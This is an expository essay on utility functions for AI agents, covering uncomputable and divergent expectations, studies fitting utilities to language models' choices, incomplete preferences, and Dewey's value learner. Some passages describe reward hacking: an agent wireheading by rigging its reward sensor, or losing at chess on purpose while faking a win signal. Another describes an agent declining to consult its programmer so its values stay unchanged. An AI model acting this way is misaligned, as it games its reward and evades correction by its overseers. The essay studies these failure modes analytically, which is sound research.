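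Demski's answer is that the agent doesn't have to evaluate complete histories. It only needs a probability that it will ever press, which it updates as the days pass. For example, let the probability of never pressing be 0.1 and the probability of pressing on day t be 0.9/2ᵗ, so that it is 0.45 for day 1 and 0.225 for day 2. At the start, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After n days without a press, 0.9/2ⁿ of the original probability of pressing remains, and the original 0.1 for never pressing is still there. The conditional probability that the agent will press at some point is therefore

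(0.9/2ⁿ) / (0.9/2ⁿ + 0.1) = 9/(9 + 2ⁿ),

and the expected utility is 10(9 − 2ⁿ)/(9 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 0.220 | −5.61 |
| 10 | 0.009 | −9.83 |

These expectations average as the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms require. On day 1 the agent has a 0.45 chance of pressing the button and a 0.55 chance of not pressing it. Pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth 6.36, so the average weighted by those chances is 8, the agent's initial expectation. If the agent chooses by comparing the two events, it will press at once.

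Two histories can agree for any finite number of days and still have utilities of 10 and −10, but the expected utilities of events change gradually. As n grows, the expected utility of "no press in the first n days" falls towards −10, the expected utility of "no press ever". It falls only because the agent gives "no press ever" a positive probability. If the agent gave that event probability zero, it would remain certain of pressing eventually, so its expected utility would stay at 10 however long it had waited, and it would never have a reason to press today rather than tomorrow.

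An optimal policy may not exist when waiting increases utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an agent that receives utility 1 − 1/t if it first acts on day t and 0 if it never acts. Acting on day 2 gives 0.5 and acting on day 100 gives 0.99. Whichever day the agent picks, the next would be better, so no policy (a rule that selects an action after every possible history) is optimal. The agent could still settle for 0.99. The problem arises because the utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never acts. Utility approaches 1 as the agent waits longer, but it is 0 if the agent waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter show that, in their setting, a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy.

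Demski prefers logical induction, in which an agent's expectations behave like market prices and may change in any way that doesn't make them too easy for traders to exploit. When waiting increases utility, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would press it later. Demski considers this belief coherent but fallible, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. He accepts that people who built such a system might object strongly to what it did, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

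### Kosoy's random program

The agent in the table can calculate its expectations because its probabilities follow a simple formula. In a review of the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that this happens often and gives a case where it fails. In her example, someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each digit of its code, runs it one step a day, and presses the button on the day it halts, if it ever does. Anyone with a coin and a computer can generate these histories day by day. But if h is the probability that such a program halts, the expected utility at the start is 20h − 10, and no program can compute h to arbitrary accuracy.

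To see why, suppose that a program could calculate h as accurately as we liked. We could then run all programs side by side until the ones that had halted accounted for all but a tiny part of h. Any short program still running would never halt, because if it did, it would add more to h than the part that was left. By calculating h accurately enough, we could therefore decide whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

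Waiting doesn't help either. Let hₙ be the probability that the random program halts within n steps, which the agent can calculate by trying out all the relevant coin tosses. After n days without a press, the probability that the button will ever be pressed is (h − hₙ)/(1 − hₙ). The agent can't calculate this number on any day, because it could then work backwards to h. It can use hₙ as a lower bound on h. The bound gets closer to h as n grows, but the agent can't tell how close it is.

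So assigning utility to events doesn't by itself make expectations computable, since the probabilities may be the obstacle. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and thinks researchers should understand the computable ones better before generalizing. In the discussion, Demski said he wanted the broadest account of rational preferences so as not to exclude any that people actually have. I think both positions are reasonable, but the button example doesn't help much in choosing between them, because it is hard to name a person whose values depend on an endless series of days.

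Kosoy agrees with Demski that it is a mistake to define an agent's goals in terms of microscopic physics, because the agent would have to redefine them whenever its physics improved. But she thinks preferences on events offer at most a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of each one, and include a proof of something useful about agents that follow these rules. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms only constrain how an agent ranks the propositions it already has. Kosoy adds that we don't have to give up utility functions to solve the problem. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that keeps a utility function but changes how the agent calculates expectations, though she admits it has caveats.

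### Outcomes that are not universes

Another commenter thought the whole problem came from the phrase "possible world". To reason about a coin toss, we need only the outcomes heads and tails, not two universes that differ in how the coin landed. On this view, ordinary probability theory is enough, as long as we don't mistake its outcomes for universes.

This is right for the button. The outcomes are "first press on day 1", "first press on day 2" and so on, plus "no press ever", and each has a positive probability under the probabilities in the table. The utility of an outcome is then the expected utility of the event that contains only that outcome, and the usual formula gives the utilities of events from those of outcomes. So once we know the probabilities, we can calculate either set of utilities from the other. The table needed only conditional probability, and Demski accepts that an agent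 could update in the same way in the standard framework.

One participant in the discussion went further and proposed just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", which make the utility trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent can't observe either directly. It can observe only whether it presses on a given day, so the outcomes must record what happens each day. He then considered starting each history with an extra digit, which is 1 if a press ever occurs. A program could compute the utility from that digit alone. But a 1 followed by endless 0s isn't a real history, because it records a press that happens on no particular day, and a program can't rule out that string by reading finitely many digits.

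In an atomless algebra, no outcome has positive probability, so we can't get an outcome's utility from the utility of an event. We can still construct idealised worlds. Marshall Stone proved that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as an algebra of sets. We can think of each point in those sets as a complete and consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition. Samet and Schmeidler use Stone's theorem to treat Jeffrey's propositions as events. They then define the utility of a point as the derivative of v with respect to P, where v(A) is the contribution of event A to total expected utility and P(A) is its probability.

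The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that this derivative exists. In the version that Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch (2011), in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative*, state, μ and λ are two measures, μ is finite, and μ is zero for every event for which λ is zero. There is then a function h such that

μ(A) = ∫ h dλ, with the integral taken over A,

for every event A. (This h has nothing to do with Kosoy's halting probability.) If we put P in place of λ and v in place of μ, then h is the utility function. Since v can be negative, we apply the theorem separately to its positive and negative parts.

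For example, suppose a spinner stops at a random point between 0 and 1, and the interval from a to b has contribution v = b² − a². The probability of the interval is b − a, so its expected utility is a + b. As the interval shrinks around a point x, its expected utility approaches 2x, which gives the utility function u(x) = 2x. But a single point has probability zero, so we could change the utility of the point 0.5 from 1 to a million without changing the expected utility of any event. Preferences on events therefore determine the utility function on idealised worlds only up to events of probability zero.

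A program may also be unable to find that function. Hoyrup and colleagues prove that no program can calculate h from λ and μ in general, even if it can look up the measure of every basic event to any accuracy. In the hardest cases, the task is as difficult as turning a growing list of a set's members into a test of membership. For example, we can list the programs that halt by running them all and noting each one that stops, but no program can test whether an arbitrary program will halt. So an agent might be able to calculate the expected utility of each basic event even though no program can calculate the corresponding utility function on idealised worlds.

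Their standard of computability is more lenient than Demski's, because a program only has to be accurate on average. By this standard, the button's utility is computable with the probabilities in the table. A program that prints 10 if it finds a press in the first N days, and −10 otherwise, has an average error of 18/2ᴺ, which is below 0.01 when N is 11. The button's utility is uncomputable only if the program must be right for every history, including the all-zero one. But Hoyrup and colleagues show that other examples are uncomputable even by the lenient standard.

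Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy to make several points at once. We can attach both beliefs and utility to events without assuming worlds. An uncomputable utility function is less strange if it merely underlies a coherent set of expectations. None of this is a reason to stop using utility functions, and it fits the commenter's modest reading of outcomes.

### Expectations that do not exist

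In Kosoy's example the expected utility exists, although no program can compute it, but sometimes it doesn't exist. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that receives an endless sequence of perceptions and gives some positive probability to every environment that a program could simulate. Its utility function depends on the perceptions and has no upper bound, and for any number m, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m. He proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined.

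Suppose the utility is the number of the day on which a light first comes on, or 0 if it never does. If the probability for day t is 0.9/2ᵗ, the expected utility is 1.8. But an agent that considers every computable environment must take into account short programs that produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in some list prints. De Blanc shows that B exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each n, some environment runs the program that prints B(n) and turns on the light no earlier than day B(n). The probabilities of these environments get smaller as n grows, but they stay above a positive bound that a program can compute from n. B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound for infinitely many n, and each time the environment's probability times its utility is at least 1, so the sum that defines the expected utility can't converge.

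These environments ignore what the agent does, so the same problem affects every policy. The light's utility is never negative, so every policy has infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the utility is unbounded below as well as above, the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc lists several possible remedies. The agent could consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own perceptions. He says the assumption that it cares only about its perceptions may be his most questionable, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. The simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

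This gives the reductive view a better argument for computability than the one about using the function. When histories are strings of 0s and 1s, every utility function that is computable in Demski's sense is also bounded. The program that computes it stops on every history, so there is some number of digits it never reads beyond. There are only finitely many strings of that length, so the program can print only finitely many answers. The light's utility isn't computable in this sense, for the same reason as the button's. But computability isn't necessary for finite expectations. De Blanc mentions a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. This utility is uncomputable and unbounded, yet its expected value is finite for every policy.

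Even with a bounded utility function, an agent that considers every program has to deal with programs that stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter study this problem in order to extend AIXI to other utility functions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights environments by simplicity and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. No algorithm can remove every program that stops making predictions, so the probabilities of the possible next perceptions may add up to less than one.

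One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The designer then has to assign utilities to histories that end as well as to endless ones. The other treats it as ignorance about what comes next, and allows any distribution of the missing probability over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter then evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which for bounded utilities equals the lowest expected utility across these distributions. Suppose an agent predicts a press with probability 0.5 and no press ever with probability 0.3, and its predictions break off before any press with probability 0.2. If death has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5(10) + 0.3(−10) + 0.2(0) = 2. On the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation is that the button is never pressed, so the value is 0.5(10) + 0.3(−10) + 0.2(−10) = 0.

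The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward on step t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its value. On the death interpretation, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. On the ignorance interpretation, the smallest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation after the interaction ends earns 1 on every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

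The pessimistic value has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and nonnegative, and programs can approximate it and the probabilities from below, then a program can also approximate the best policy's value from below. This can fail on the death interpretation, for example when some rewards are negative. But ease of computation is not evidence about whether a break in the predictions means that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

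## Language models' choices: do they fit one utility function?

Theorists gave the agents in the last section their utility functions. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, which learns to predict text and then to answer in the ways its developers want. But we can ask a model to choose between two possibilities, and check whether its choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that the more capable ones have coherent value systems. Other researchers have since reproduced the fit, but their experiments cast doubt on how much it means.

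### Fitting utilities to pairs of answers

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". In each prompt, they gave a model two of these as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only a letter. They call the descriptions outcomes, but most of them describe events. Receiving a kayak leaves nearly everything else about the world open, and it could happen on the same day as a fall in poverty.

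They asked the model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each option. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they sampled only about 9,000. After a random first batch, a program picked pairs of descriptions that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so no fixed ranking would reproduce the data exactly. The researchers therefore fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each option varies from one occasion to the next. In the version they chose, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of option x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and different options vary independently. The probability of choosing x over y is then

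P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The means then serve as the utility function.

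Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by using the fitted utilities to predict which option a model would choose more often in held-out pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with a correlation of 0.756. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were random.

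None of these models is newer than 2024. The researchers also repeated the exercise on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different option labels and rephrased questions, and after long stretches of unrelated software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so the regularity doesn't come from one particular prompt.

### Do lotteries get the average utility of their outcomes?

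Consistent choices between pairs determine only the order of the options. In the Thurstone model, the spacing between utilities comes from how much the answers vary, so two options are far apart if the language model almost always chooses the same one. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the spacing comes from choices between gambles. These two measures could easily disagree. Someone might choose $20 over $10 every time and $1,000,000 over $20 every time, although the second gap matters far more to her.

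Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, matches the average utility of its outcomes. They added lotteries to the options and fitted a utility to each one from the model's choices, as they did for every other option. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1.2 and $0 has −0.4, the average is 0.4, so a fitted utility of 0.7 for the lottery gives an error of 0.3. The mean error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.874.

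Mazeika and colleagues also tested events whose probabilities the prompt didn't state. By the formula for the expected utility of an event, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should follow from the utilities of the various Democrats winning and their chances of winning. The error again fell as capability rose, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.676 in their preprint. A mismatch here could come from the probabilities as easily as from the utilities. In both tests, errors shrank from weaker to stronger models, but this doesn't show that any model satisfies the formula.

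The study's most widely quoted numbers rely more heavily on the spacing. To compare how a model values lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the curve a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives at which two curves are equally high. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose both curves have a = 0.5 and the Japanese curve is 1.15 higher. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.5 ln(10) is about 1.15. If a were 0.25, the same difference in height would give a ratio of a hundred to one. For a given difference in height, the ratio becomes more extreme as the model's answers depend less on the number of lives.

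The wording of the prompt also matters, because it presents the options as observations and has the model choose which implied state of the world is better. This is close to asking which would be better news. But news that a thousand people have escaped death also implies that they were in danger, and how surprising that is may differ between countries. So the model could prefer one piece of news to another even if it wouldn't sacrifice some people for others.

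### Small improvements and dollar amounts

If a model chooses one option over another, it should still choose that option after it is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with descriptions from *Utility Engineering*. For each description they wrote a ladder of seven versions, which strengthen or weaken the one property that makes the option worth choosing. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model checked them. They then had each model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, which took about 420,000 queries per model.

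Each ladder and alternative give a curve of seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's version. The curve passes if it never falls as the option improves. The models included three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a later generation than the ones Mazeika and colleagues used:

| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
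| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size made more coherent choices when they could reason before answering. But the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, which is evidence that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single small dip makes the whole curve fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder independently had a 90% chance of not lowering the win rate, only about 53% of curves would pass. These scores are therefore compatible with a utility function that predicts most individual choices. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always chose the ladder's option, even in its weakest version, would pass with a flat curve. The results show at least that a model's choices can fit a utility function well overall and still include many local reversals.

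The strength of preferences is harder to fit to one utility function than their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a user wants and asked them to estimate the user's preferences in dollars. These are the user's preferences, not the models' own, but the estimates matter for value learning because some systems already use such estimates to choose on a person's behalf.

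In one kind of question, a model estimated how much the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In another, it estimated how much the price of the second of two offers would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the listed prices are $300 and $350. The first flight would leave her $100 better off and the second $150, so she would be indifferent if the second price rose by $50. If the model answers $120 to the second kind of question, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

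Ford and colleagues averaged over repeated questions, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency, and gave every item the value that fitted best. They still found large disagreements in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which is reasonable for a $50 difference between flights but less so for rents. A model could also rank every pair consistently and still fail, because the test compares amounts.

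### Two careers and a small raise

In all the experiments with forced choices, the model has to answer A or B. Every pair therefore gets a win rate between 0 and 1, which the researchers interpret as a preference or, near one half, as indifference. The model has no way to report that it can't compare the options, so the questionnaire has the completeness axiom built in.

Suppose a woman is offered a career in law and a career in teaching. They are good in such different ways that she prefers neither. The law firm then raises its salary offer slightly. She prefers the new law offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to teaching.

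If she had been indifferent between law and teaching, she would have preferred law with the raise to teaching, because anything better than law would also have been better than teaching. She still had no preference after the raise, so her preferences have a gap. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give teaching the same utility as both law and law with the raise, and those two utilities are different.

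A set of utility functions can represent her, if we say that she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Let one function give more weight to security and the other to a sense of purpose:

| Option | Utility by security | Utility by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 4 | 8 |
| Law | 7 | 4 |
| Law with a small raise | 8 | 5 |
| Law with a raise five times as large | 12 | 9 |

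Both functions rank law with the small raise above law alone, but they disagree about whether teaching is better than either of those options. Both rank law with the larger raise above teaching, so she would take it. Someone can therefore have no settled preference between some options and still choose firmly when the difference is large enough.

If a researcher makes her choose repeatedly, she might pick teaching over law about half the time, whether or not law comes with the small raise. A Thurstone model can fit this almost perfectly by treating the gap in her preferences as noise in the utility of teaching. For example, law could have a mean utility of 0 and law with the raise a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, while teaching has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The model then predicts that she chooses law with the raise over law 99% of the time, but over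 teaching only 54% of the time.

This works only because a single option varies so much. Suppose the school also offers a small raise, and she always prefers teaching with the raise to teaching without it. Teaching can then have a large variance only if the means of its two versions are far apart, but in that case one version would be clearly better or clearly worse than law. No means and variances fit all her answers, even roughly. One could look for gaps in a model's preferences by finding a pair where it chooses each option about half the time, then making small improvements to both options. The ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built could also reveal gaps, as stretches where the win rate stays near one half while the option gets better. However, their main score doesn't distinguish these stretches from ordinary curves.

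When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this preference for one position is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. As evidence, they show that in many models the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split.

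That supports averaging, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a gap would also produce a 50–50 split. A better test would be to raise the $3,000 to $3,100. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it should now take the money in both orders. If it kept answering A, it might have a gap, like the woman who is unmoved by the raise, or it might just favour the letter A when a question is hard. The three amounts in the example aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

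Researchers can also let a model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a prompt for moral dilemmas with four possible answers: one action, the other action, "Equal" and "Depends". The last two let a model distinguish between options that are equally good and options it can't rank without more information. The researchers leave both answers out when they construct a ranking, and separately report how often they occur. This is more informative than a forced choice, but the ranking covers only the pairs for which the model chose an action.

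People who rate AI systems face the same restriction. Developers often show them two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the model on the results. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from her. She may pick differently on different days, and the system will treat this as error. The paper concludes that such a system should not assume that her preferences are complete.

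### Money pumps and completeness

The usual argument for completeness is that traders could exploit anyone whose preferences have gaps. Suppose the woman holds the offer of law with the small raise, and a trader offers to swap it for teaching. She prefers neither, so she may accept. The trader then offers law without the raise in exchange for teaching, and she may accept again. She has now given up the raise for nothing, and the trader could continue with lower and lower salaries. If she were instead indifferent between teaching and law with the raise, she would prefer teaching to law without the raise and refuse the second swap.

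This argument has a weakness, because the woman's preferences merely permit the swaps, whereas someone with cyclical preferences wants to make every swap that ruins her. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the woman can exchange law with the raise for teaching, but she must then refuse law without the raise. This prevents her from being exploited, even though she still has no preference between law and teaching.

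Under this policy, she never ends up with something worse than an option she refused, provided that her preferences are transitive, she can always keep what she has, and she accepts any better offer that the policy allows. To see why, suppose she ends up with X after turning down something better, and let Y be the first better option she turned down. If she turned down Y before she took X, the policy would have forbidden X. If Y came later, she must have refused it because it was worse than some option Z that she had already turned down. But then Z would also be better than X, which contradicts Y being the first.

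The policy also limits what a trader can gain from fees. If each swap costs $100, she might pay once to exchange law with the raise for teaching. She would refuse to swap back, because she would have law with the raise again but be $200 poorer than when she started.

This protection makes her choices depend on her past. She refuses to give up teaching for law without the raise, but someone with the same preferences who had never had the better law offer might accept. A defender of completeness could object that options refused long ago should make no difference now. That may be right, but it is a separate principle about rational choice, and the money pump argument was supposed to persuade people by showing a loss. If she can avoid the loss, the argument shows only that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a rule for sequences of choices and enough memory to follow it.

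*Utility Engineering* asked language models each question in a separate prompt, with no record of what they had turned down, so the answers don't show whether a model would follow a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it had already turned down. A model working on a long task could keep a record and follow that rule. The threat of exploitation is therefore not a good reason to expect capable AI systems to have complete preferences.

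### Does a model pursue what it chooses?

A fitted utility function shows that a model's answers to a certain kind of question are regular enough to predict. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to show more, so they also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a substantial result, since they could have named any of several options. But it only compares models' answers to two kinds of question about hypothetical situations.

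Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for an effect of models' preferences on their work. They first repeated the original procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

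They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, and leaving out ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Pieces written for preferred outcomes also did no better than pieces written with no prize.

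The models could write better when prompted differently, and the judges could detect the improvement. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the piece won 76.8% of the time. Pieces from prompts that called the model "world-class" beat those from prompts that called it "skilled" 61.2% of the time. Pieces written for a prize tied to a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no prize on offer.

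This shows that a function can predict nearly all of a model's choices between outcomes but almost nothing about how hard the model will work to bring them about. It doesn't prove that the models lack preferences. In three of the four domains the prizes were lives saved, so even the low-ranked ones were good causes, and a conscientious translator might work equally hard for two charities while preferring one. The effect of harmful causes also shows that consequences sometimes matter.

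Even if a model did pursue its fitted function, someone would still have to decide whether it should. Mazeika and colleagues thought some of the values they found were unacceptable, and they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger model played six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers chose this target because they regard citizens' assemblies as a fair way to settle contested questions, but the votes in this one were themselves the choices of a language model.

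Developers may be adopting such targets unintentionally. Smart and colleagues observe that alignment researchers increasingly replace human raters with language models. If a developer trains a new system on those ratings, the older model's choices, and any unintended preferences they reflect, become part of the new system's target.

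## Dewey's value learner: maximising a function not yet known

A value learner has to act while it is still finding out what to pursue, so it can't collect choices first and calculate a utility function afterwards, as researchers did with language models. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed a rule for how to act in the meantime.

### Why not maximise reward?

In reinforcement learning, a person or program sends an agent a numerical reward, and the agent learns to get as much of it as possible. Dewey objected that, in the real world, this method can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not the goal people want them to have. Someone who rewards an agent for winning at chess wants it to win, but the agent's goal is the reward, and the two goals agree only as long as winning is the best way to get it.

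Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a sufficiently intelligent agent could otherwise alter its own sensor to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. Researchers call this wireheading.

A designer could instead give the agent a utility function on chess positions, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a false signal would gain it nothing. This works because we can write down what counts as a win in chess, but nobody can do the same for making people happy. If the agent is a neural network, its designers may not even know how it represents the situations the function has to evaluate. Dewey wanted an agent that maximises a utility function without anyone having to write that function down first.

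### The rule

Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate functions and an evidence rule, which gives each candidate a probability in the light of what the agent has done and observed. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, compares it to AIXI, but Dewey's agent maximises expected utility across the pool instead of expected reward. In simplified notation, the score of an action is

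score(a) = Σₕ P(h|a) Σᵤ P(U|h) U(h),

where the first sum runs over histories h and the second over candidates U. The symbols mean the following:

- a is an action the agent could take now.
- h is a complete history, which lists everything the agent does and observes up to some final moment.
- P(h|a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes a, given what it has already observed. It includes the agent's predictions of its own later actions.
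- U is a candidate function, and U(h) is the utility it assigns to h.
- P(U|h) is the probability that U is the target, given everything in h. The evidence rule supplies this number.

The agent takes the action with the highest score. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives an example from a comedy sketch that shows why P(U|h) depends on the whole history. An agent assigns a probability of one half to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked for people and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which function is right, and it will then be certain of the answer.

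| History | Probability of the cake function | Cake function | Death function | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "cake", bakes one cake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks, hears "death", causes three deaths | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask, causes three deaths | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the agent expects each answer with probability one half, asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Not asking scores 1.5, so the agent asks.

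Armstrong warns that a small change to the formula reverses this decision. Suppose the agent evaluates every history with its present probabilities of one half, instead of the probabilities it would have at the end of that history. A history with one cake is then worth 0.5 and a history with three deaths is worth 1.5. Asking now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, while not asking still scores 1.5. The agent refuses to ask because, judged by its present values, it would make worse decisions after learning the answer.

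### A single known function

The last column of the table doesn't depend on the agent's choice or on how likely each history is. We can calculate it in advance for every possible history:

F(h) = Σᵤ P(U|h) U(h).

The score then becomes

score(a) = Σₕ P(h|a) F(h),

which is the expected utility of the event "the agent takes a", with histories as the outcomes and F as the utility function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the same combined function. An agent that had F from the start, and had never heard of candidates or targets, would make exactly the same choices as Dewey's value learner.

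The value learner therefore maximises F, not an unknown function. A program can calculate F for any history if it can calculate the candidate utility functions and their probabilities, so the agent is uncertain only about which history will occur. Nobody could write down the target utility function, and Dewey's design moves that difficulty into the evidence rule. He writes that the agents can learn any utility function "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence".

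This is still progress, because we can often specify how to find something without being able to specify the thing itself. For example, "Pay whoever wins the election" is a complete instruction before anyone knows the winner. An evidence rule could likewise be much easier to write than the function it leads to.

But the agent can't use observations to discover that its evidence rule is wrong. Suppose one rule treats the programmer's spoken answers as evidence of what she values, while another relies on what she does when nobody asks. If she praises salads and eats cake, the two rules will favour different candidates, and an agent with either rule will regard its own conclusion as what the evidence shows. A designer could make the agent uncertain between the two rules, but would then have to supply a further rule for deciding between them. (The usual choice of evidence is human behaviour,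 which has limits of its own.)

One also can't tell from F how much learning is going on, because a pool containing only F, with probability one, produces the same behaviour as the original pool. Armstrong and colleagues note that the combined function can't be used to tell whether the learning process behind it is good.

Everitt and Hutter show that a natural evidence rule can fail badly. In their model, the agent ends up in a state s, receives a reward r, and keeps only the candidate utility functions that assign utility r to s, because the reward is supposed to report the state's true utility. Every remaining candidate then gives s utility r, so their weighted average is also r. The value learner therefore ranks actions by expected reward, and is no better protected against wireheading than the agents Dewey rejected.

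Suppose a chess agent gives probability 0.9 to a function that rewards winning and 0.1 to one that rewards losing. It loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. The winning function assigns −1 to a loss, so the false report rules that function out. Only the losing function is left, and the agent has done as well as possible by that function.

### Candidates without a common scale

The formula adds utilities from different candidate functions, which makes sense only if they use the same unit. Suppose that function 1 gives act a utility 1 and act b utility 0, and that function 2 gives a utility 0 and b utility 1. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, then a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.4, so the agent picks a. Doubling function 2 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but b now scores 0.8, so the agent picks b.

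We can't use evidence about the target's preferences to choose between the two versions of function 2, since both fit those preferences equally well. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's choice which version it used either, because doubling function 2 has the same effect here as leaving it alone and changing the probabilities to 3/7 and 4/7. Only the product of a candidate's probability and its scale matters, so a designer who assigns a candidate a probability has settled little until she also fixes its unit.

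Philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right, and economists have it when they compare different people's utilities. One response is to rescale every candidate function by some statistical property of its values. The simplest method equalises the range, which is the difference between the values of the best and worst options, and so treats that difference as equally important whichever candidate is right.

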